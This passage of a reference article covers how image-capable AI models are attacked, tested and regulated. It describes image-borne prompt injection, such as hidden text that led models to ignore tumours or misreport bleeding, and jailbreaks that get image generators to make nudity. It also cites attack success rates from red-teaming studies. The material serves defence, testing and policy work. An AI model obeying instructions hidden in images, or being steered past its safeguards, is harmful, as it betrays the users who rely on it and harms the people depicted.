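# Security Standards for Image-Capable AI Models: Who Sets Them and How They Are Enforced

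## What image-capable models are and how their security fails

An image-capable model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes images as input, produces or edits them, or both. It is a kind of multimodal model, which works with more than one type of data. These models are used in chatbots that answer questions about screenshots and in apps that turn written descriptions into pictures or replace the background of a photograph. Security standards for these models set out how well they should withstand attacks and attempted misuse. Technical bodies write many of the standards. Legislatures, regulators and courts add binding rules, and companies that control app stores and payments set their own terms.

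### How a model reads and makes pictures

Most models that read images were developed from text models. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, works on tokens, which are short pieces of text that the model represents as lists of numbers. It writes an answer by predicting one token after another. To let such a model take in pictures, engineers put two components in front of it, a design that *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of visual tokens, each a list of numbers that captures something of what the picture shows. A projector then converts each visual token into a list of the length that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model processes the converted tokens together with the typed text to write its reply.

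Pictures and words therefore end up in one sequence. According to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), tokens from images and other non-text inputs make up over 80 per cent of the sequence in most reasoning tasks. When someone sends a photograph with a two-line question, most of what the model processes usually comes from the photograph.

Many image generators use a method called diffusion. Developers add random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures and train a model to remove it. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from noise alone and removes it in steps, with the user's description steering each step towards an image that fits the words. An editing model also takes an existing photograph as input. It keeps the parts the user didn't ask to change and generates the rest, so it can turn an ordinary snapshot of a real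 person into a convincing picture of something that never happened.

A single model can do both jobs. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes one that was trained on a mixture of text and images from the start, rather than built on a finished text model. It predicted text better, generated better images and answered questions about images better when some of its internal layers handled only text tokens and others only image tokens. This finding is about quality, not directly about safety, but it shows that text and images can take partly separate routes through the same model.

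### The image as a way in and the image as the harm

Standards for these models have to deal with two kinds of failure. An input image can carry an attack into a system, or the model can produce an image that is itself harmful.

Attacks through images usually rely on image-borne prompt injection, in which instructions hidden or placed in an image make a model act against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a scanned letter, and the assistant follows an instruction addressed to it in the scan, perhaps without the user ever noticing.

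The weakness behind this is older than image input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with a database attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Developers can prevent the database attack by fixing the command in advance, so that whatever a visitor types is treated only as data. Language models have no such separation, because they predict the next token from instructions and documents alike. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's software to approve the candidate, and concludes that nobody may ever fully eliminate the problem. The same reasoning applies to images, since visual tokens join the same sequence as the words.

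The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the system around the model can do. An assistant that only describes pictures will give a false description, while one that can send email or release money can do more serious harm. David C therefore trusts fixed limits on what the system may do more than filters that look for suspicious phrases, since an attacker can always reword those phrases. One such limit, from an online exchange between two developers, is that a model handling material from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. David C adds that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Someone must then judge how much risk is tolerable, which is not purely an engineering decision.

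With harmful pictures, by contrast, the model does what its user wants and someone else suffers. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary from Inside Privacy, lists fraud, blackmail, defamation, intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material among the growing criminal uses of generated content. It also says that sexual deepfakes of particular people disproportionately affect women and girls. A nudification tool is an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. Some are built only for this purpose, but general-purpose products can also make such images, as the controversy over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok showed in 2026.

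The legal definition of a deepfake covers more than faces. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a deep fake in *Article 3* (European Commission) as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles a real person, object, place, entity or event, and that somebody would wrongly take for genuine. A forged photograph of a real car with a dent it never had fits that definition. Insurers already encounter such forgeries. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reports that doctored photographs and invented paperwork can now be made with a few taps, and that insurers say their defences have not kept pace.

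Many generators have safeguards against such uses, but people get round them with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. A jailbreak can look like a prompt injection, but the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and normally the victim in a prompt injection. Users harmed by an injection have reason to complain, switch supplier or sue, which gives companies some commercial reason to fix the problem. Companies have much less commercial reason to prevent harmful pictures, because someone who makes an intimate fake of a classmate won't report the product as defective, and the classmate was never a customer. Preventing such pictures therefore depends more on outside rules.

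### Why safeguards built for text do not carry over

When a developer adds a vision encoder to a text model trained to refuse dangerous requests, the model often fails to refuse such requests when they arrive as images. The simplest reason is that a filter scanning typed text misses words inside a picture, but the problem also lies in the model itself.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three image-reading models by giving them written safety guidance at the moment of use and then presenting harmful requests either as text or inside an image. The guidance worked less well against images in all three models. In one, the attack success rate, which is the share of hostile attempts that get past the safeguards, rose from zero with text to about half with images. The comparison used only 100 test samples, all from one collection, so the size of the gap could easily differ elsewhere.

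One explanation is how the model represents images. The numbers that stand for an image tend to sit apart from those that stand for text, a separation researchers call the modality gap. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models with a wider gap were more likely to answer harmful prompts unsafely. That correlation could have another cause, but when the researchers deliberately narrowed the gap during training, existing defences worked better, some by up to 18.2 per cent, which makes the explanation more credible. They also traced the gap to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data, and found that it persists through later fine-tuning. A company that receives the finished model cannot go back and repair that first stage.

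A picture can also change what harmless words mean. "How do I open this?" is an innocent question beside a photograph of a jam jar, but more doubtful beside one of somebody else's front door. The question and the photograph may each be harmless alone, so a check that examines them separately can pass both. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) describes training aimed at such cases. It scores an answer as a success only if it is both safe and useful, so refusing everything would rightly not count. On one model the gains were uneven, about eight points on one benchmark and half a point on another, which suggests that the balance is hard to strike.

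Even with better training, an image generator cannot always tell whether an intimate picture of an adult is abusive, because that depends on consent, which the image does not show. A safeguard can look for nudity, a known person's face or signs that the subject is a child, but it cannot tell whether the woman in an uploaded photograph agreed to the edit. A provider can still refuse all requests for such pictures, but that means refusing some lawful ones.

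### Who is who in an insurer's app

Most organisations that use an image-capable model did not build it. For example, a motor insurer might offer an app that estimates the cost of repairing a dented door from a driver's photograph, and approve small claims without staff review. The insurer designed the app, but the model that reads the photographs belongs to another company.

The app is invented, but it is close to what insurers are already using or exploring. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, most of them still at the trial stage. They relied heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models that others had trained. The German insurer Allianz started its staff assistant on an OpenAI model in 2023 and by early 2025 was offering employees OpenAI models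 for chat and image creation. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* lists simple car claims and property damage assessments among the tasks for which the company is exploring AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a job themselves.

Six parties have a stake in the imagined app.

| Role | In the insurer's app | What that party can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI company that trained the model | Training data, refusals, built-in safeguards |
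| Host | The company whose computers run the model | Access, logging, the version in use |
| Integrator | Whoever built the claims app on the model | Instructions to the model, filters, what the app may do |
| Deployer | The insurer that uses the app to handle claims | Payment limits, human checks, whether to use AI at all |
| User | The driver who uploads the photographs | The pictures and words that go in |
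| Person depicted | A passer-by or the other driver in the shot | Almost nothing |

One company may hold several of these roles. The insurer is both integrator and deployer if its own engineers wrote the app, but only deployer if it bought the app from a software firm. To the insurer, the AI company is a third-party model provider, meaning an outside company whose model runs inside someone else's product. The developer often hosts its own model, but the insurer can host it instead if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Hosts often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the US standards institute, NIST (2025), warns that compression can add weaknesses. An attacker can also prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but turns harmful once someone compresses it by a common method.

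The law groups the parties on this list differently. Under the European Commission's text of Article 3, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider", whether or not the model is its own. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but not for personal, non-professional purposes, so the driver with the dented door is not a deployer. The Act's umbrella term for the parties in the chain, "operator", does not include the person depicted.

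Suppose an uploaded photograph contains a written instruction that makes the app approve a claim it should have refused. The developer trained a model that follows instructions written in images, the integrator let the model's answer trigger a payment, and the insurer chose not to require human review. Each can blame the others, and jurisdictions differ in how far they let each one shift responsibility.

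### From a standard to a penalty

World trade law distinguishes standards from mandatory rules, though people often use "standard" and "rule" interchangeably. The American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) gives the World Trade Organization's definitions: a standard is a document from a recognised body with which compliance is voluntary, while a technical regulation is mandatory. Here, "law" means any binding duty that a state imposes, whether in a statute, a regulation or a court's judgment.

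Conformity assessment means showing that a product meets the requirements that apply to it. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes testing, which measures a characteristic, from inspection, which is regular checking, and certification, which is written assurance from an independent body. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. According to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, the assessor may be a first, second or third party. In the insurer's case, these could be the AI company checking its own model, the insurer checking its supplier, or an outside laboratory checking either. The word "assessed" on a product page therefore means little until the reader knows who did the assessing. The AI Act uses "conformity assessment" only for the requirements it places on high-risk systems.

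Supervision is a public body's ongoing monitoring of products and companies. In the EU, market surveillance authorities do much of this work. These national bodies check products already on the market and can order them changed or withdrawn. Enforcement is the action an authority or court takes in response to a breach, such as ordering a repair, imposing a fine or awarding damages.

In the insurer's case, the pieces could connect as follows. A law requires the app to withstand foreseeable attacks but does not list them. A standards body writes the detailed requirements, such as testing the app with instructions placed inside photographs. An assessor runs those tests and records the results, and the insurer launches the app. A supervisor later receives complaints, asks for the records and finds that the insurer has since switched to a new version of the model without repeating the tests. It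 orders the insurer to stop automatic payments until someone tests the new version, and a fine may follow. The system is much weaker if any piece is missing. Without a standard, companies have to guess what the law requires, and if no supervisor enforces the standard, compliance depends on goodwill or on customers who insist on it.

Even a complete arrangement cannot make a model fully secure. NIST observes that many defences are based on experiment and have no provable guarantee. It also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, there are prompts that will trigger that behaviour. Testing is still worthwhile because it closes off many attacks and makes the rest harder, perhaps too hard for most attackers. But a test only measures how often a model failed under certain conditions. Organisations must still decide whether that risk is acceptable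 in a claims app, or in a generator open to anyone with a photograph of a neighbour, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks deliberately does not cover how they should do so.

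## How the security of an image-capable model is tested

A security test turns a general requirement, such as "the claims app must resist instructions hidden in photographs", into a measurement, usually an attack success rate. Two competent testers can report very different rates for the same model because they define failure differently, choose different attacks or allow a different number of tries. A rate therefore means little unless readers know how the test was designed.

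### From a forbidden outcome to a number

A tester begins by defining the outcome that must not happen. For the insurer's app, that might be approving a claim that it refuses when the hidden instruction is absent. The tester then has to run every photograph twice, with and without the instruction, because the app will mistakenly approve some bad claims even without it.

A successful attack is harder to define for an image generator, because people disagree about what a picture shows. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, had members of their own team sort about 1,300 generated images into three groups: no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successful attacks. The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.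 Kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, but only 0.24 to 0.38 for hate, graphic violence, suicide and self-injury. A rule against graphic violence is therefore harder to test than a rule against nudity, however good the model is.

Next the tester assembles the hostile prompts and images. A published collection quickly becomes less useful, since developers can train a model on it or block its prompts one by one. According to *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the industry consortium MLCommons has a practice set of prompts for its safety benchmark and withholds the official set. For its jailbreak benchmark, it tells the owners of the tested systems which attacks it used but does not publish them. This protects users but prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

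The settings used in a test matter as much as the model. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried one attack method on the same generator, first with a permissive filter and then with a strict one, and the success rate fell from 8.3 per cent to zero. OpenAI offers customers two moderation levels for its GPT-Image models, one much more permissive than the other. A good result at the strict level does not show that an integrator's product running at the permissive level is secure.

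Testers usually have another model judge the outputs, because people cannot look at hundreds of thousands of answers, and that model's mistakes affect the result. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, found only 8 per cent of the images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 that humans had marked as explicit. InternVL2, a model that reads images, found 79 per cent, but only about a third of the images it flagged were real violations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given detailed written criteria, was the best judge in the comparison. It found 70 per cent, and about two-thirds of the images it flagged were real violations. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore had humans confirm the successes behind their main results. Changing the judge also had a large effect on older claims. By NudeNet's count, one earlier attack method succeeded with 17 of 33 prompts, but the stricter judge accepted only 3 of 990 images.

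The last step is to report the rate with its uncertainty. If 13 of 100 attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8 and 21 per cent. With 130 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to between 11 and 15 per cent. Many headline figures are based on far fewer cases. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covers a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face undressed a woman on request. If the nine had been a random sample, the share among all such tools could be anything from about 45 to 94 per cent. They were among the most prominent tools, so the result is good evidence about those nine but weaker evidence about the rest.

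### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Attackers seldom stop after one refusal. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | After 5 attempts | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
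| 13% | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A safeguard that stops 97 attempts in 100 will fail at least once almost half the time when someone tries 20 times. That chance matters for the claims app, because a fraudster needs only one success. In a public image generator, every success may mean another victim, so it is more informative to multiply the success rate, p, by the number of attempts, k, to get the expected number of successes. If 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed, a million hostile requests would produce about 1,000 harmful images.

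A perfect score needs the same care, because a vulnerable model can resist every attack in a test by chance. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 attempts with no successes, a true rate as high as 3 per cent is still plausible, and the table shows how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed at that rate. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

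Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they are not in practice, so the formula is only a rough guide. Repeating a prompt adds little if the model reliably refuses it. If 13 per cent of prompts always worked and the rest never did, an attacker who sent a single prompt 20 times would still have only a 13 per cent chance of success. Attackers who learn from each refusal do better than the formula predicts. Providers can reduce an attacker's chances by suspending an account after several refusals or by blocking an attack once they have seen it. The rule of three is also limited to the kinds of attack the tester tried.

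An alternative is to measure the effort an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. This cost reflects attackers' repeated attempts and what they learn from them, and non-specialists can interpret it more easily than a percentage. The leaderboard covers help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but it has no equivalent for harmful pictures.

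### Jailbreak tests for models that read images

The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark compares a model's answers to plainly risky questions with its answers when someone tries to get around its safeguards. Goel and colleagues define the resilience gap as the share of safe answers before the attack minus the share under attack. The benchmark's text-and-image part pairs each of 200 images with two short texts, for a total of 400 prompts. One prompt combines a picture of a bleach container with a question about whether to drink it, so the hazard comes from the image and text together.

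Testers submit the 400 prompts unchanged, then alter them with two attack tactics and submit them again. Across five open-weight models, the share of safe answers fell from 83.25 to 57.98 per cent, a drop of about 25 points. In the text-only part, which covered 39 models, the drop was about 20 points. The two parts used different prompts and tactics, so the five-point difference can't be attributed to images.

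Individual results also differed widely from the average. One tactic worked every time against one model and never against another. The drop was almost 30 points for prompts about suicide and self-harm but less than 14 for violent crime. One of the five models gave more safe answers under attack than before it. That can indicate good defences, but Goel and colleagues note that an attack can also confuse a model into giving a harmless answer.

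The judge in the text-and-image part was given descriptions written by people instead of the pictures, because earlier research had found that many models misunderstood the images. In a check against human judgments, it rated 5.5 per cent of unsafe answers as safe and 9 per cent of safe answers as unsafe. Those error rates come from the unaltered prompts. If they also held under attack, a simple correction would put the true share of safe answers at about 91 per cent before the attack and 61 per cent after it, a drop of nearly 30 points. The judge's errors would then have made the models look slightly more resilient than they were.

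Goel and colleagues present all this as a draft. The tests were in English, and those with pictures used single exchanges. MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which leaves out the closed commercial models that many integrators rent, and it published the results without naming the models. A full version was due in early 2026, but in June MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the public results page for the text part, still showed anonymous draft results. The benchmark currently covers only models that answer in words, though MLCommons lists attacks on image generators among its plans and says it wants to bring the image part up to the level of the text part. The benchmark's grades aren't estimates of risk. Goel and colleagues note that an attacker has to succeed only once, so by that reasoning any rate above zero might be nearly as bad as any other.

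A more basic criticism, made in *MMJailBench* (2026), is that existing benchmarks often vary several things at once: the harmful aim, the wording around it, the content of the picture, and whether the instruction arrives as text or inside the image. When a model fails such a test, its developer can't tell which of these caused the failure. A regulator who ordered a repair based on such a score would also have difficulty checking that the repair worked.

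### Prompt injection in medical images

Image-borne prompt injection needs a different kind of test, in which an honest user asks an ordinary question and the image contains the attack. Much of the early evidence comes from medicine, where testers know the correct answer in advance.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each of six kinds of image, including CT scans, ultrasound and photographs of skin. They asked the models to describe each image and then added instructions to ignore the tumour, some in text that a person would not easily notice. The final analysis covered 594 attacks on four models, all from 2024, that could recognise the organ in at least half of the images.

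The reported attack success rates were 33 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 for Reka Core and 67 for GPT-4o. These figures are close to the increase in each model's rate of missed tumours under attack. GPT-4o missed 22 per cent of tumours in clean images and 89 per cent in altered ones. A tester who counted every missed tumour as a success would have reported 89. Subtracting the ordinary mistakes isolates the effect of the attack, which is also the reason for running the insurer's photographs twice. But a missed tumour harms the patient whatever caused it, so both numbers belong in a report.

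The researchers also tried two defences, telling the model to answer ethically and having a second copy of it check the first answer. These did not help three of the four models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut successful attacks from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent of the scenarios, which is still far too high for medical diagnosis.

Those models have since been superseded, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. Some of the same researchers tested four models on 100 video clips in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). They measured accuracy on tasks such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge. When misleading text stayed on screen throughout the clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80 to 50 per cent correct, OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65 to 24, and the open-weight Qwen 2.5-VL from 70 to 16. Text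 that appeared only briefly did less damage, at least to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which stayed above 70 per cent.

The attack worked in both directions. On ten clips without bleeding, a false message that bleeding was present reduced Qwen's accuracy from 70 to 3 per cent. When the false message was that nothing was bleeding, asking the models to reason step by step helped Qwen but made o4-mini-high perform worse, so a defence that works for one model may harm another. The study shows that the problem persisted beyond the first generation of image-reading models. Because the samples were small and the models date from 2024 and 2025, it cannot show how large the problem is in the models that hospitals could buy at the end of 2026.

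For newer models, a buyer often has to rely on the developer's system card, a technical report that accompanies a release. Many cards include prompt-injection tests. These are first-party assessments, in which the developer chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and which safeguards are switched on. A low attack success rate in a card may be accurate, but nobody can compare it with a rival's unless both companies ran the same test. If a card combines attacks through web pages, emails and pictures in one figure, the insurer, whose app depends on photographs, can't tell how well the model handles them.

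### Where the 13 per cent figure comes from

Press coverage of the EU's ban on nudification tools has quoted success rates of 3 to 13 per cent for bypassing image generators' filters. The upper figure appears to come from Kharlapenko and colleagues, who report human-confirmed success rates of "up to 13%" on DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2.

The figure is a maximum and does not describe how often an ordinary user's forbidden request would succeed. The prompts came from an automated system that searched for successful strategies and reused the best ones. The system also generated three images per prompt and counted a success if any of them broke the rules. If the three images were independent, a 13 per cent rate per prompt would correspond to about 4.5 per cent per image. The 94 per cent chance after 20 attempts in the table would require 20 prompts and 60 images.

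The study also measured a different harm from the one in the ban. Its main category was female nudity generated from written descriptions, whereas a nudification tool starts from a photograph of an identifiable person. A generator could be good at refusing one kind of request and poor at refusing the other. The 13 per cent is best used as evidence that heavily protected commercial generators still fail under determined attack, not as an estimate of how often they undress real people.

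The same study shows that a low rate can be misleading. Three older attack methods scored zero on DALL·E 3 once humans checked the results. Anyone who had tested only with those methods would have reported no failures, and the rule of three would have given a low upper bound for the true rate. A better search for attacks then found failures. High published rates were also unreliable, since methods with reported rates of up to roughly 30 per cent fell to near zero under the stricter judging.

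*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published when the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, reports an audit of nudification sites that Mantzarlis carried out with Benjamin Shultz. They uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to the ten most popular sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), eight removed items of clothing and six undressed the figure completely without payment. The only safeguard the auditors found was a checkbox to confirm consent. One upload per site, with no elaborate attack, was enough to show that most of them had no meaningful protection.

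### Who may test for illegal images

The auditors could avoid harming anyone by using a picture of a woman who does not exist. That precaution does not make it lawful to test for child sexual abuse material, because many countries criminalise realistic synthetic images of this kind as well as photographs, and possession alone can be an offence. A tester who asks a generator for such an image breaks no possession law if it refuses, but if the safeguard fails, which is the result the test is meant to find, the tester has an illegal image and risks prosecution.

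This helps to explain why outsiders have the fewest public measurements for the content that legislators forbid most firmly. Kharlapenko and colleagues covered nudity, violence, self-injury, hate and suicide, but not child abuse material. The text-only part of AILuminate includes child sexual exploitation, but it tests only written output.

Under recital 13 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban on AI systems that make child abuse material should not prevent the use of a system where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the conduct is not criminal because the person had a legitimate reason for it. The recital expressly includes red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the ban. This is helpful, but a recital only explains how to read a law, and this one depends on defences in 27 national legal systems. A laboratory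 with a clear defence in one member state may have none in another. The wording is also tied to checking compliance, so a researcher collecting examples for another purpose would be less certain of a defence.

Providers have their own reason to want clear permission for testing. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if, among other things, they "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The recital sets no maximum attack success rate, but a provider can hardly demonstrate a reduction unless someone is allowed to measure it.

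In November 2025 the UK government instead proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular testers, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, to check whether models can produce child abuse material. Testers would know before starting whether their work is lawful, and the government could attach conditions on storage, deletion and staff welfare. The drawback is that ministers choose the testers, so independent researchers without authorisation would not be protected.

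US federal law gives testers less protection. Its definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that viewers could not distinguish from those of a real child, and Congress wrote the main offences without an exemption for red-teaming. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This may protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but it is poorly suited to a test with hundreds of deliberate attempts, especially since it does not cover producing the images. Developers can test indirectly, for example by checking whether the model refuses the request before generating an image, or whether it keeps sexual content and images of children strictly apart. These checks are useful but leave some doubt about what the model would do if every barrier failed.

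Contracts can be an obstacle even when no crime is involved. Providers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so the insurer that wants to attack its own claims app may need written permission from the company whose model it rents. It should ask before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

### Government institutes as testers

Two government bodies test leading models, though neither is a regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Most of their published work concerns cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the strength of safeguards in general. Less of it concerns images, although the UK institute set up a team with the Home Office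 in 2025 to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make child abuse images.

The institutes' main advantage over outside researchers is access. Academic testers usually attack a model through the same interface as any customer, and they cannot test some models at all. Kharlapenko and colleagues left out the popular image generator Midjourney because it had no public interface suitable for controlled tests. The institutes can get much more access when a company agrees. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving the UK institute prototype safeguards and versions of models with some protections removed, so that its staff could test one layer of defence at a time. CAISI, working on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, found a way to take over the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. With only the public interface, testers might have needed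 much longer to find an attack, or one layer of defence might have stopped them before they could find a weakness in the next.

Both institutes get this access through agreements with companies. Governments set them up without legal power to demand a model, delay its release or order a repair, though proposals for mandatory outside testing would change that. A company can decide which models to share and how long before release, and the agreement may limit what the institute publishes. A company that cooperates also risks findings that a less cooperative competitor avoids.

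An institute needs no invitation to test an open-weight model, and CAISI evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. But a downloaded model lacks the filters and account checks that a host may add, so the institute learns little about any particular service built on it. Likewise, the insurer could not learn from even a thorough government test of the model whether its claims app, with its own instructions and payment limits, would approve a claim supported by a forged photo of a dent.

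## How standards bodies write AI security standards

The insurer cannot wait for a government institute to test its claims app, so it needs written requirements that its engineers and suppliers can follow and an assessor can check. Standards bodies write such requirements, mostly in committees whose members' employers pay for their time. For example, ETSI, a European standards organisation with roots in telecommunications, adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025.

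### From a British code to a European Standard

A proposal for new work at ETSI needs the support of at least four members. ETSI's members include equipment makers, software companies, universities and government departments, and companies pay an annual contribution that rises with their turnover. The UK government supplied a nearly complete text for EN 304 223. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI and said it would take the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, EN 304 223 also builds on guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

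ETSI's committee on securing AI published the text as a technical specification in April 2025. Technical specifications are the quicker kind of ETSI document because a committee can approve them without a vote of national standards bodies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the specification has 13 principles, divided into 72 items that a company can track.

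A European Standard does need that national vote, in which larger countries' votes count for more. The document history in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) shows that the approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day. National bodies also consult within their own countries. Slovenia took public comments until 30 November and published its version on 6 January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). All national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

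The British code became a European Standard in just over ten months, which is fast for a standards body. The standard started from the code's text, and its definition of end-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of companies. Whoever brings the first full draft has a large say in the result, because a committee can amend a text more easily than replace it.

### What the standard requires, and of whom

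EN 304 223 covers an AI system from design to disposal. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Most duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and on system operators, who run it in their organisation. In the claims example, the AI company is a developer and the insurer is a system operator. The insurer is also a developer if its own engineers built the app.

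| Step | Who takes it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system to withstand hostile and unexpected inputs | Developer and operator | Shall |
| Limit the system's permissions to those it needs | Developer and operator | Shall |
| Tell the operator about threats the developer cannot resolve | Developer | Shall |
| Test before release and again before deployment | Developer, then operator | Shall |
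| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Developer and operator | Shall |
| Use independent security testers | Developer and operator | Should |
| Share test findings with the operator | Developer | Should |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Developer | Should |

The duty to limit permissions, which David C also recommends, would stop engineers from giving the claims app payment access it does not need. The standard's weak point is how information is shared between companies. The AI company must warn the insurer about a threat it cannot fix, but it can conform without sharing its test results. The insurer would then know that hidden instructions are a problem, but not how often they succeed.

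Even a "shall" requirement binds only companies that choose to follow the standard or agree to in a contract. The Estonian catalogue entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports. The insurer could still make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract, which is probably its most practical use.

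### What the standard leaves out about images

Only one provision in EN 304 223 mentions multimodal models. It requires developers to manage the risk from functions a system does not need, and ETSI gives the example of a multimodal model in a system that uses only one kind of data. This is sensible for a text chatbot, whose developer can switch off image uploads, but it does not help the claims app, which cannot work without photographs.

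The introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, which includes injection through images. But the provision on analysing threats gives other examples: tampering with training data, reconstructing that data from a model's answers, and working out whether it included a particular record. The general duty to withstand hostile inputs is broad enough to include photographs, so a careful insurer would test them, but one that tested only typed text could still argue that it had conformed.

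The ETSI standard treats security as protection of the AI system, so it largely leaves out harmful pictures. Under the standard, developers and operators should tell users which uses are prohibited, but no provision deals with consent or a person's likeness. The closest category for the person depicted is "affected entity". ETSI's definition covers people who are "not directly affected" by AI systems, which looks like a drafting slip. The only provision that mentions affected entities recommends supporting them after a cyber security incident. A woman whose colleague makes an intimate fake of her would struggle to rely on it, because the colleague didn't break into any system.

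The standard also sets no maximum attack success rate. Operators choose their controls based on cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". ETSI has a companion document, TS 104 216, on checking conformity, but an assessor who follows the main text can confirm only that the insurer tested its app and acted on the risks it found, so two insurers with very different failure rates could both pass.

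### Certifying a process or testing a result

A management-system standard describes how an organisation should assign responsibility, record risks and correct mistakes. An auditor can then certify that the organisation follows such a process. A performance standard sets a level that the product itself must reach. For the claims app, it might require that hidden instructions cause a wrong approval in at most one of every 1,000 photographs when tested with a specified set of attacks and number of attempts. EN 304 223 falls between these types because it requires particular security measures but does not set a performance level.

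The best-known management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint AI committee has 48 participating members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). A 42001 certificate shows that a company has an organised way of managing its AI work, but it does not measure how often the company's model obeys instructions hidden in a photograph.

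The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management but ruled it unsuitable because its aim and concept of risk differ from the Act's. In 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore follow 42001 conscientiously and still give little weight to the people who appear in photographs.

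The Commission's checklist for standards that support EU law favours products over processes. Tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 304 223 would probably do badly on that checklist because its first principle is about staff training and it lets the operator decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The delayed standards for the AI Act

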